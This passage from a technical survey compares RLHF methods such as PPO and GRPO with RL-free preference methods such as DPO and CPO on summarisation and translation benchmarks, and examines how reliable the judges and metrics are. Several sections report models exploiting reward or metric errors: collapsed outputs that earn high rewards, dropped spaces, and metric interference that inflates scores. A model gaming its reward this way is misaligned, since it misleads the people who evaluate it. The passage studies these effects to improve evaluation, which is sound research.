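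| Reward model's agreement with | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3.5's choices | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time. PPO was therefore raising a score that often favoured summaries the final judge rejected. A team that trained a single 1-billion-parameter model could have reported that PPO succeeded or that it failed badly, depending on the seed.

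Huang and colleagues also trained DPO on the same pairs in the same order. DPO's implicit reward picked the human-preferred summary less often than the ordinary reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. The researchers suggest that DPO has the harder task because it has to change the probabilities of many tokens to express a preference. A reward model only has to produce one number at the end of a summary, and a small change in its last layer can change that number a lot.

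The finding agrees with Shi and colleagues' experiment, in which a reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce. However, the test is not fully fair, because DPO used the reward model's learning rate, which is more than seven times the best rate Mahadik and colleagues found for DPO on a 4-billion-parameter chat model. Ranking summaries written by others is also a different skill from writing one, so the result supports the claim that RLHF has a better training signal but does not show that it produces better summaries.

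### Eighteen algorithms on equal budgets

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran by far the largest comparison on TL;DR, with more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 TPU hours. They give the number of algorithms as 16 or 17, though their results cover 18. Every method started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On TL;DR, they trained with a 2-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, with a simple rule that combined ROUGE with a length penalty. On HH dialogue, they used only a reward model.

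Each algorithm had the same compute budget and three settings to tune, usually with three values each, which makes 27 combinations per task.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | $10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 |
| DPO only: regularisation weight | 0, 0.1, 0.5 |
| GRPO only: group size | 10, 20, 50 |
| PPO and REINFORCE: sampling temperature | 1, 1.5, 2 |

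The best runs were selected by reward and ROUGE, and each model's win rate against the SFT model was then measured on 200 prompts. The main judge was a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the second was a 2-billion-parameter reward model.

| Win rate against SFT (%) | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 7B judge | TL;DR, 2B judge | HH, 2B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 | 65 | 63 |
| Online DPO | 69 | 69 | 62 | 67 |
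| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 | 66 | 64 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 | 66 | 48 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 | 60 | 62 |
| General preference optimisation | 64 | 49 | 61 | 46 |
| Rejection sampling optimisation | 61 | 66 | 58 | 61 |
| Direct reward optimisation | 61 | 58 | 58 | 52 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 | 54 | 57 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 | 52 | 56 |
| Actor-critic | 56 | 59 | 53 | 55 |
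| Inverse Q-learning | 52 | 54 | 49 | 51 |
| Exact preference optimisation | 51 | 48 | 48 | 43 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 | 48 | 49 |
| Policy iteration | 48 | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| Path consistency learning | 45 | 45 | 41 | 42 |
| Deep Q-network | 35 | 42 | 32 | 36 |

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. It changes the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. The version with a baseline first subtracts the expected reward from that reward. Best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the best of its own samples.

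In Spangher and colleagues' experiments, DPO beat PPO by 11 points on summaries and 10 on dialogue. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so it learned from fresh answers, as PPO does. The result shows that the DPO loss can compete with reinforcement learning when both use fresh answers, but not that offline DPO can do so without sampling during training.

DPO is 6 points behind GRPO on summaries and 1 point ahead on dialogue, but with 200 prompts, neither gap is clearly different from zero. Some other methods rank differently on the two tasks. IPO ties with DPO on summaries but is 18 points behind it on dialogue, so a loss that does well on one task won't necessarily do well on the other.

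The judge's accuracy limits how much weight any of these numbers can bear. Spangher and colleagues estimate it at 70%. If its errors were random, a model with a true win rate of $p$ would have a measured win rate of

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

If the judge made random errors at its overall rate, even a model that always beat SFT would score only about 70%, but GRPO scored 75%. Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain the result. Either the judge was more accurate on these summaries than it was overall, or some of its errors favoured GRPO. Human ratings of the GRPO, DPO and PPO summaries would show which.

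The methods had equal tuning budgets, but may not have benefited equally. PPO's third tuned setting was the sampling temperature. Its grid left out batch size and advantage normalisation, both of which greatly improved PPO in Xu and colleagues' programming tests. GRPO and DPO did best on TL;DR at the lowest learning rate in the grid, so even lower rates might have helped them.

Some details are also hard to reconcile. The grid accounts for only about 1,450 of the 3,500 runs, and it doesn't include $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is listed as the best learning rate in several cases. The best regularisation weight for DPO on summaries was 0. If this weight were the $\beta$ in the standard DPO loss, the loss would be constant and the model would learn nothing, so the weight must do something else in the paper's code. Anyone copying these settings into another library should check what each one does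 there.

The published samples give another reason to read the output. One model repeated the fragment "increa" until it ran out of room, and Spangher and colleagues warn that such collapsed models sometimes earned high rewards. Even among the samples they present as good, several omit the space after a full stop. The same fault was worse in Huang and colleagues' failed 1-billion-parameter runs. Small models may learn to omit spaces to fit more content into a short summary.

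### Whether PPO represents RLHF well

Spangher and colleagues followed up *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024), which compared PPO and DPO with REINFORCE and two of its variants. *Back to Basics* argued that PPO's limit on each update suits language models poorly, and found that REINFORCE and RLOO could outperform PPO. Spangher and colleagues considered the evidence persuasive but the tuning limited. In their own larger search, REINFORCE with a baseline also outperformed PPO, scoring 11 points higher on summaries.

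He and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries fit this pattern, with RLOO 14 points ahead of PPO. In *RED*, however, Li and colleagues found that PPO did better than RLOO. Starting from LLaMA-7B, their PPO model beat SFT in 56.5% of GPT-4's verdicts and their RLOO model in 51.5%, although the RLOO wins, ties and losses add up to only 93%. PPO also scored higher than RLOO on the reward model.

On balance, it is risky to use PPO alone to represent RLHF on summarisation, as it is on dialogue. In He and colleagues' experiment, offline DPO roughly matched PPO but scored 13 points below RLOO. Adding RLOO or GRPO to a comparison takes little extra work once the reward model exists.

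The mismatch described earlier between the reward model and GPT-4 looks even worse in Li and colleagues' average rewards. With LLaMA-7B, DPO's average reward was −0.055 and the SFT model's was −0.051. A team looking only at these averages would have concluded that DPO had achieved nothing, although GPT-4 clearly preferred DPO's summaries.

The mismatch also affects comparisons between reinforcement learning methods. Li and colleagues tested a version of PPO that spreads the reward over a summary's tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. Ordinary PPO beat SFT more often than this version did when the reward model was the judge (77% against 64%), but the new version did slightly better when GPT-4 was the judge (60.5% against 56.5%).

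Li and colleagues suggest that DPO may have performed worse than SFT with LLaMA3-8B because the preference data was low quality. But DPO did well with LLaMA-7B on the same dataset, so poor settings for the newer model are at least as likely a cause.

### Why win rates from different papers don't compare

On TL;DR, Huang and colleagues' best PPO model won nearly 80% of its comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model won 61%. The test conditions differed too much for these figures to show that PPO is better. Only one of the two papers compared PPO's and DPO's win rates directly, and in that paper DPO's was higher.

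| Study | Starting model | Opponent | Judge | Win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J, 6B | Human references | GPT-4 | DPO 61%, PPO 57% |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9B | Human references | GPT-3.5 | PPO nearly 80% |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA3, 8B | Own SFT model | GPT-4 | DPO 41.5%, PPO 79% |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma, 2B | Own SFT model | Gemma, 7B | Online DPO 69%, PPO 58% |

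The opponent alone can change a win rate considerably. Suppose an SFT model beats the human references 40% of the time, and a DPO model beats that SFT model 69% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's win rate against the references is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{0.69}{0.31} + \log\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right) = \sigma(0.80 - 0.41) \approx 60\%$$

One paper could report 69% for this model and another 60%, and both figures would be correct. When methods are compared against the SFT model they were trained from, a weak SFT model makes all of them look better.

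Judges and prompts also vary, even between papers that use the same data. Chen and colleagues used PairRM, a small model that compares two texts, because it agreed well with GPT-4 and cost less. Huang and colleagues adapted the DPO paper's prompt for GPT-3.5, adding an instruction to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence.

Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting the actual summaries and having one judge compare them on the same posts. Huang and colleagues have released the SFT models, reward models and PPO models for every size and seed. A team can train DPO from the same SFT checkpoints and test it against the released PPO models, with four seeds on each side and no new PPO runs. The team could also use the released reward models to label new summaries for an online DPO arm.

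## Machine translation: metrics, test sets and results

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model trained with GRPO, had the best automatic scores in 15 of 16 translation directions at WMT25, the 2025 edition of the Conference on Machine Translation's yearly competition. Human annotators placed it in the top group in only three (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Its reward came from two kinds of metric that were also used in the automatic ranking.

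Most comparisons of RL-free methods with reinforcement learning on translation have the same problem, in that they take the training signal from one metric and measure the result with a related one.

### Automatic metrics

BLEU is the oldest metric still in wide use. It counts how many of a translation's word sequences also appear in a human reference. If $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that match, $c$ is the translation's length and $r$ is the reference's length, then

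$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\big)\,\big(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\big)^{1/4}$$

The first factor penalises translations shorter than the reference. Like ROUGE, BLEU is a poor measure of meaning. If the reference is "My boss refused to pay me for overtime" and the translation has "agreed" in place of "refused", the four precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and BLEU is 0.59 even though the translation means the opposite. A related metric, chrF, counts sequences of characters, which works better for languages with many word endings.

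Neural metrics learn from human ratings of past translations and have largely replaced BLEU.

| Metric | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | Source, translation, reference | A predicted human rating |
| XCOMET | Source, translation, optional reference | A rating, plus the spans it takes to be errors |
| MetricX | Source, translation, optional reference | A predicted error score, so lower is better |
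| CometKiwi | Source and translation only | A predicted human rating |

CometKiwi is a quality estimation metric, which needs no reference translation, so it can score a new translation of any text during training. XCOMET and MetricX can also score translations without a reference. COMET, XCOMET and CometKiwi come from one group of developers around the company Unbabel, and MetricX comes from Google. A fifth metric, GEMBA, prompts a general language model to rate the translation.

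These metrics often disagree about individual passages. Kocmi and colleagues sorted each metric's scores for a paragraph into ten bands, from the worst system to the best. For 24% of translations, two metrics' scores fell at least six bands apart.

The metrics can also miss the same errors. CometKiwi takes no input specifying the target language. On English to Egyptian Arabic, many WMT25 systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic rank in that direction but a human score of 3.2 out of 100.

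### How people rate translations

WMT25 used two protocols for human ratings. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), an annotator marks each error in a passage as minor or major, then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score more consistent. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators also assign each error to a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a formula turns the errors into a score. A common scheme subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so a passage with one major and two minor errors gets −7. MQM gives more detail about the errors but costs more than ESA.

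Both protocols need several annotators, because individual ratings are noisy. At WMT25, the correlation between annotators who scored the same passages was only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese. It was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where agreement was easy because some systems averaged above 70 points and others below 5. Two models trained from the same SFT checkpoint will be closer in quality, so agreement between annotators will be more like that for Chinese.

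### Which test sets are current

WMT publishes new test texts every year, so recent ones are less likely to be in a model's training data. The WMT25 texts with English sources cover news, social media, speech, fiction and dialogue. Systems received whole documents, in segments of about 100 words. For news, speech and social media, the organisers used a model to pick the documents that looked hardest to translate. For the human evaluation, they then kept the half of the data on which the systems' translations differed most. These selections also suit a comparison of DPO and GRPO, because the two methods' translations of easy sentences may be nearly identical.

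The WMT25 organisers have released the texts, system outputs and human judgements, so a new model can be compared with 60 existing systems. WMT26 moves further from plain sentence translation. A model card on FriendliAI for one WMT26 entry lists 23 official language pairs and describes samples that come with written instructions on how to translate. New comparisons should use WMT26 texts where the language pairs are suitable, and WMT25 for its public human ratings.

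Older test sets need more care. FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 professionally translated sentences per language, is still a popular test set, but the best-known preference-tuned translation model was trained on both its development and test portions. Any later model built from that one has therefore also been exposed to the test data.

Reference translations can also be worse than system output. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 WMT25 directions that had them. As with ROUGE, a metric based on similarity to a reference can therefore give a better text a lower score.

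### How large a metric difference people notice

A gain of half a point on XCOMET may be too small for people to notice. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) uses thresholds for score differences from research by Tom Kocmi and others on how often people agree with a metric about which of two systems is better. An estimated agreement of 80% requires a gap of at least 1.24 points on XCOMET or the largest version of CometKiwi, and at least 0.53 on the smaller 2022 version. On COMET, a gap of just over 1 point corresponds to agreement of more than 90%.

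A gap below the threshold can still be real, but the metric alone is then weak evidence about what people would prefer. The thresholds also assume that neither system used the metric in training. If one did, a larger gap is needed, and nobody has measured how much larger.

### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system's output and evaluates it. Interference is direct when the metric selects translations during use, and indirect when it influences the model's weights, as in preference training. As with a reward model, optimising a metric raises quality but also exploits the metric's errors, and both effects increase its score. Evaluating with a second metric may solve only part of the problem, because metrics with similar training data and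 architecture make some of the same errors.

In the best-of-16 example from the discussion of judges, the score rose by 2.5 units, of which 1.25 were real improvement. If a second metric shared half of the error variance, it would report a gain of

$$1.25 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.25 \approx 1.87$$

The second metric is closer to the truth than the first, but it still overstates the improvement by half.

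Pombal and colleagues measured this with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The model writes 20 translations of a sentence, a metric scores each one against the others as references, and the system outputs the one with the highest average score. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter translation model on English to Chinese, with greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) as the baseline.

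| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

Selecting by COMET raises COMET by 1.16 points and lowers BLEURT, while selecting by BLEURT raises BLEURT and lowers COMET. In both cases, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX improve and chrF falls by 3 to 4 points. These results don't clearly show whether either method improved the translations, because the neural metrics may share biases and chrF may penalise good translations that use different words from the reference.

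The effect also appeared at WMT24, where a system that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in all 11 directions on automatic metrics, but not with human annotators. Pombal and colleagues tested whether a different metric would have ranked it more accurately, but the other neural metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, did no better. On a measure of agreement with the human rankings, where 1 is perfect, COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and XCOMET 0.820.

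MINTADJUST, a proposed correction, learns to predict the interfering metric from several other metrics on systems that never used it. The prediction replaces the inflated score. With the default set of metrics, it raised agreement only from 0.8277 to 0.8278, and from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems. Other combinations of metrics and training systems reached 0.866. The correction may be useful for a first ranking, but the gain depends on choices that a team would have to make without human ratings to guide it.

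Their experiments covered MBR decoding and training-data filtering, but not preference training. They expect indirect interference to be weaker, and the filtering results support this. Filtering improved scores on most metrics, although the best filter differed between metrics. Reinforcement learning, however, applies the metric to thousands of new samples, so it may behave more like repeated selection than a single round of filtering.

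### A protocol against interference

To compare CPO or DPO with GRPO on translation, a team can take these steps:

1. Use one metric, such as CometKiwi, as the training signal for both methods. It labels the pairs for one and supplies the reward for the other.
2. Choose checkpoints with a metric from another family, such as MetricX.
3. Evaluate with a prompted language model that played no part in training, and report chrF as an alarm. A sharp fall in chrF while the neural scores rise means that somebody should read the translations.
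4. Repeat the final runs with the metrics swapped, so that MetricX trains the models and CometKiwi chooses the checkpoints. If GRPO leads only when its reward and its evaluator are related, interference is the likely reason.
5. Have annotators who don't know which model wrote what mark errors in the same documents from both models and from the SFT model.

The fourth step roughly doubles the cost of the final training runs, so a team with a small budget could skip it. The fifth is harder to replace. At WMT25's pace for English to Japanese, 378 annotations per system at 89 seconds each take 9.4 hours. Annotating the output of three models in one direction would take about 28 hours, which is affordable compared with the training.

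Changing the metric family does not remove errors that all metrics make. *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a German notice asking people to recycle *only completely* emptied containers. One translation dropped both "only" and "completely", and another dropped just "completely". CometKiwi gave the worse translation 69 points and the better one 45. MetricX also ranked the worse translation higher, giving it a lower error score (4.03 against 5.25). A model trained on either metric could learn to omit details, and evaluation with the other metric would not reveal the problem.

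### Preferences that come from metrics

Human preference pairs are scarce in translation because annotators must read both languages well, and each language direction needs its own annotators. At the WMT25 rate for Japanese of one second per source word, rating two translations for each of 20,000 source sentences of 21 words would take more than 230 hours. Researchers therefore usually use a metric to choose the better translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues added 1,000 human-labelled pairs to their 20,000 metric-labelled ones and found that the added pairs made little difference.

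This changes what the comparison is about. GRPO with CometKiwi as the reward is reinforcement learning on a metric, and only loosely RLHF, because CometKiwi learned from human ratings of other systems' translations and nobody compared the outputs of the model being trained. The RL-free side also differs, because a DPO model that trains on its own translations, ranked by CometKiwi, corresponds to self-sampled DPO in the grid of training arms, not to offline DPO on human choices.

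This makes a fair test easier in one respect, since both methods can use the same signal. But the result is then weak evidence of whether DPO can learn as much as RLHF from a fixed set of human judgements.

### CPO: loss and data

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) is the most widely used RL-free method in translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues started from DPO and replaced the reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every translation the same probability. The reference terms then cancel, leaving

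$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The first term of the loss raises the probability of the chosen translation relative to the rejected one. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen translation, which keeps the model near good translations without a reference model. Dropping the reference model saves memory and time.

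For the pair in the earlier worked example, the trained model's log-probabilities are −58 for the chosen answer and −55 for the rejected one. The DPO loss is 0.403 because that gap has narrowed since the start of training. CPO's preference term is higher, at 0.854, because the chosen answer is still less likely than the rejected one.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues justify the change with a theorem. If the reference model were an ideal model of the preferred translations, the CPO preference term plus a constant would be an upper bound on the DPO loss. The bound holds because no probability exceeds 1, and it can be very loose. If the ideal model gave the two translations log-probabilities of −50 and −60, with $\beta = 0.1$, the bound would exceed the DPO loss by between 5 and 6, when typical losses are below 1. Because the bound can be this loose and nobody trains DPO with an ideal reference model,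 the case for CPO rests on its results.

The training data came from FLORES-200, in ten directions between English and five other languages. Each source sentence had three translations: the human reference, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model to be trained. The largest versions of CometKiwi and XCOMET scored all three. The researchers labelled the translation with the highest average score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and dropped the middle one. Even the rejected translations were often good. When the researchers instead made poor ones by deleting and swapping words in the chosen translations, nearly all of the gain in translation from English disappeared.

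They trained the same starting model with SFT, DPO and CPO. Each cell gives the CometKiwi score followed by the XCOMET score.

| | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.66 / 92.76 | 81.50 / 86.74 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 / 92.54 | 81.99 / 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 / 92.25 | 81.36 / 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 / 94.05 | 82.43 / 89.11 |

CPO clearly performs best, and DPO does slightly worse than no training. But DPO ran for only one epoch with the default $\beta$, and adding the SFT term to its loss improved it significantly, so that term may explain much of CPO's lead over DPO. Wang, Xu and colleagues later compared five losses on a newer 9-billion-parameter model, and CPO's lead over DPO nearly disappeared. On XCOMET, SimPO scored 88.74, CPO 88.59, DPO 88.48 and KTO 88.39, while ORPO was further behind at 87.86. This agrees with Gorbatovski and colleagues'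 finding that tuning removes many of the differences between offline losses.

The metrics that labelled CPO's training data also evaluated it. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues took this seriously and tested it in three ways.

They first rebuilt the training data using only CometKiwi or only XCOMET. Each model scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than the other on the metric used to build its data, and both improved on every metric. But CometKiwi and XCOMET are closely related, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias. An improvement on BLEURT, which is outside the COMET family, is somewhat better evidence.

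Their second argument was that SFT and DPO had used the same metric-labelled data without raising the metric scores, so CPO could not have benefited from metric bias alone. This argument is weak because a method that hardly improves the model's fit to the labels won't pick up the labels' biases either.

In the third test, four bilingual raters scored English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from the starting model and from CPO, on a scale from 0 to 6. CPO averaged 5.16 and the starting model 4.86. CPO's translation was better in 37.5% of cases, worse in 22.2% and equal in the rest. With ties counted as half a win, CPO's win rate was 57.7%, with a standard error of about 2 points. CPO improved the translations, at least from Chinese to English. The raters saw no translations from DPO or from a reinforcement learning method.

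### Training towards minimum Bayes risk outputs

MBR decoding often improves translations but is slow, because comparing 20 candidates with one another takes 380 metric evaluations per sentence. Preference training can move this cost out of everyday use. The model samples several translations of each training sentence, and each one gets its MBR score, the average result when the metric compares it with the others:

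$$u(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} M(y_i, y_j)$$

Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric gives 80 for A compared with B, 60 for A with C and 70 for B with C, in either order. The average scores are 70 for A, 75 for B and 65 for C. DPO then trains on B as the chosen translation and C as the rejected one. If this works, the trained model produces translations like B without sampling and comparing candidates.

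The method needs no human references or labels. It rewards agreement among the model's own samples, so it rewards mistakes that most samples share. A GRPO model can also use $u(y_i)$ as its reward, which makes MBR scores a convenient common signal for comparing the two methods. If $u$ is based on COMET, COMET becomes an interfering metric when evaluating either method.

### M²PO: the winner depends on the signal

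Wang, Xu and colleagues provide a rare comparison of RL-free training and reinforcement learning on the same translation model with the same signals. They used GemmaX2-28-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and tested it on WMT23, translating Chinese, German and Japanese to and from English.

Their own method, M²PO, extends CPO. Each of about 20,000 source texts has eight candidate translations, four from the model itself and four from GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary CPO uses only the best and the worst. M²PO forms four pairs, matching the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, and weights each pair by its gap in reward. It also adds a loss for ranking all eight translations correctly.

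The signal is also richer, because GPT-4o-mini puts each translation into one of four faithfulness classes, and the CometKiwi score is multiplied by 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1 accordingly. In one example, the model translated a sentence about an evacuation into Chinese but left the word "evacuated" in English. CometKiwi gave this translation 80 points and a correct one 74. The classifier's factor of 0.3 reduces the 80 to 24, so the correct translation ranks higher.

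The final ranking combines this corrected score with the model's own average log-probability for the translation. The weight on the log-probability rises from 10% to 90% during training. In the table, "augmented signal" refers to this combination, and the scores are XCOMET scores. GSPO is related to GRPO but computes its updates for whole answers instead of single tokens.

| Signal | CPO, one pair | M²PO | GRPO | GSPO |
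|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 88.59 | | 89.01 | 88.94 |
| Augmented | 89.16 | 89.67 | 89.15 | 89.28 |

The untrained model scored 87.16. The table supports several different headlines:

- M²PO beats GRPO with the ordinary CometKiwi reward by 0.66 points, but the two have different signals.
- With CometKiwi as the signal for both, GRPO beats CPO by 0.42.
- With the augmented signal for both, GRPO and one-pair CPO are level.
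- With the augmented signal and all four pairs, M²PO beats GRPO by 0.52.

Replacing CometKiwi with the augmented signal raises CPO's score by 0.57 points and GRPO's by 0.14. GRPO may benefit less because part of the augmented signal rewards a model's confidence in its own translations, and a GRPO model can raise that part of its reward simply by becoming more confident. In addition, the signal was designed for M²PO.

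The candidates also came from different sources. CPO trained partly on GPT-4o-mini's translations, while GRPO trained on the model's own. With only the model's own candidates, CPO scored 88.42 under CometKiwi, which widens GRPO's lead to 0.59. This fits the advantage of fresh samples in the dialogue and summarisation experiments.

Every gap between methods is smaller than 1.24 XCOMET points, the difference at which people would be expected to agree with the metric 80% of the time. Some gaps may be no larger than the noise between runs. The paper reports M²PO without its confidence part in two tables, scoring 89.24 in one and 89.44 in the other. If two results for the same setting can differ by 0.20, a lead of 0.42 from single runs isn't secure.

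M²PO also had an advantage in tuning. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried several values for its faithfulness factors, confidence schedule and ranking-loss weight, and report the results on WMT23, the test set used in the main comparison. They give GRPO's group size but don't describe a search for its other settings. From English into the three other languages, M²PO's lead over CPO was 1.34 points on WMT23 but 0.63 on the newer WMT24, which suggests that the tuning advantage matters.

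Finally, every model in the table was trained using CometKiwi and scored using XCOMET, a related metric, so part of each gain over the untrained model may be interference. GRPO optimised CometKiwi through continual sampling, and may have gained more from this interference than CPO did. Gemini 2.0 Flash also estimated how much of the source each translation covered. On this measure, GRPO and CPO are almost equal with the CometKiwi signal, at 97.14 and 97.13. With the augmented signal, GRPO is slightly ahead of CPO, at 97.55 to 97.42, and M²PO scores 97.87.

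In blind expert ratings of 450 WMT23 translations, M²PO averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the untrained model 3.53, so the training clearly helped. The raters saw no translations from CPO, GRPO or GSPO, so these ratings can't show how the methods rank either.

The difference in training time is much clearer than the difference in quality. M²PO took about two hours to train on one H100 processor, and the reinforcement learning methods took eight times as long. This comparison leaves out the time needed to generate and classify M²PO's 160,000 candidates beforehand. Fees for outside models, including those for evaluation, came to about $20. If the gap in quality is too small for people to notice, the RL-free method is the sensible choice on this evidence.

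### What people preferred at WMT25

WMT25 provides human ratings of systems trained in both ways, though not from the same starting model. About a dozen entries used CPO or another form of preference tuning, and three used reinforcement learning. The strongest pair for a comparison is Shy-hunyuan-MT, with 7 billion parameters, and Algharb, with 14 billion. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, Li et al., 2025) describes a first phase that distils knowledge from other models and a second that uses reinforcement learning. Algharb was trained with SFT and preference tuning, and also used MBR decoding and quality estimation to choose its final translations.

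Annotators rated both systems in 12 directions. The last two rows use MQM, where scores closer to zero are better. A lead counts as clear when the two systems' ranges of possible ranks don't overlap.

| Direction | Shy-hunyuan-MT (GRPO) | Algharb (preference tuning) | Clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | Algharb |
| English–Ukrainian | 88.4 | 90.0 | Algharb |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.7 | Algharb |
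| English–Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 91.1 | Algharb |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 73.3 | Shy |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | 76.7 | Shy |
| Czech–German | 87.2 | 80.9 | Shy |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 91.8 | 84.1 | Shy |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 70.4 | None |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 3.2 | None |
| English–Korean | −2.5 | −4.4 | Shy |
| Japanese–Chinese | −6.1 | −5.8 | None |

Human raters put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead in five directions and Algharb in four. The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead in every direction except Bhojpuri, where the system evidently failed to write the language at all. Metrics alone would have suggested an almost complete victory for reinforcement learning, but the human ratings were close to a draw. The lead in Chinese looks too small to be clear, but the organisers used a paired test on ranks, which can separate systems with nearly equal averages.

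The two systems differ in base model, size, data and decoding, so the table can't show which training method is better, but it does show how misleading metrics can be in this kind of comparison. Before the human results were in, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that select translations with MBR or quality estimation. Algharb selected translations this way, but the system trained by reinforcement learning had the most inflated rank. Its reward combined XCOMET with GEMBA ratings from DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking used a smaller XCOMET and GEMBA ratings from two other language models, along with MetricX and CometKiwi. The final findings list this overlap as a possible reason for its drop in the human ranking.

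Training with the reward still seems to have produced a good model. Among systems of up to 20 billion parameters, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked highest in human evaluation for 10 translation directions. The Tencent team behind the series has since released *Hy-MT2* (2026), whose 7- and 30-billion-parameter models outperform open models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the team's own evaluations. Results for a finished system don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of data and distillation.

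RL-free systems can have inflated scores too. Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues (2025), in *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task*, trained EuroLLM-9B with CPO and used quality metrics to choose among its translations. On English to Italian, the automatic ranking placed their system far above the organisers' entry of plain EuroLLM-9B, at 7.6 against 15.2 on a scale where 1 is best. Annotators preferred the plain model, scoring it 56.6 against 53.4 for Laniqo. A team relying only on metrics would have mistaken this decline in quality for a large improvement. The Laniqo system also looked up similar human translations and applied correction rules, so CPO may not be the cause.

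## Checking drift, over-optimisation, diversity and new inputs

Two models that each beat the SFT model on 65% of prompts can still differ a great deal. One may be only slightly different from the SFT model, while the other has changed so much that it has lost skills nobody tested. A 65% win rate may still be rising, or it may be falling from a peak of 72%. One model may also give a user the same story idea ten times when the other would give ten different ideas. Either model may do badly on requests unlike those in training.

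| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Drift | Sequence-level KL divergence from the SFT model |
| Over-optimisation | Fall in win rate from the best checkpoint to the last |
| Diversity | How much repeated answers to the same prompt differ, alongside their quality |
| New inputs | Score on familiar prompts minus score on unfamiliar ones |

### Measuring drift

The sequence-level KL divergence adds up the drift over a whole answer. For a prompt $x$ it is

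$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. An exact value would require every answer the model could write, so researchers estimate it:

1. Sample at least one answer from the trained model, at temperature 1, for each of a few hundred prompts.
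2. Compute the log-probability of each answer under the trained model and under the reference model, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Average the differences.

If four answers have differences of 9, 4, −1 and 12, the estimate is their mean, 6. The answers must come from the trained model. Averaging over the chosen answers in the dataset measures something else, and often gives a negative number because training can make those answers less likely. The formula in Tang and colleagues' paper has the ratio upside down, so copying it gives the wrong sign.

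Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by comparing the two models' full next-token distributions at each position, instead of only their probabilities for the sampled token. They tested this with 512 prompts on a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. The table shows the average estimate and its standard deviation with one sampled answer per prompt.

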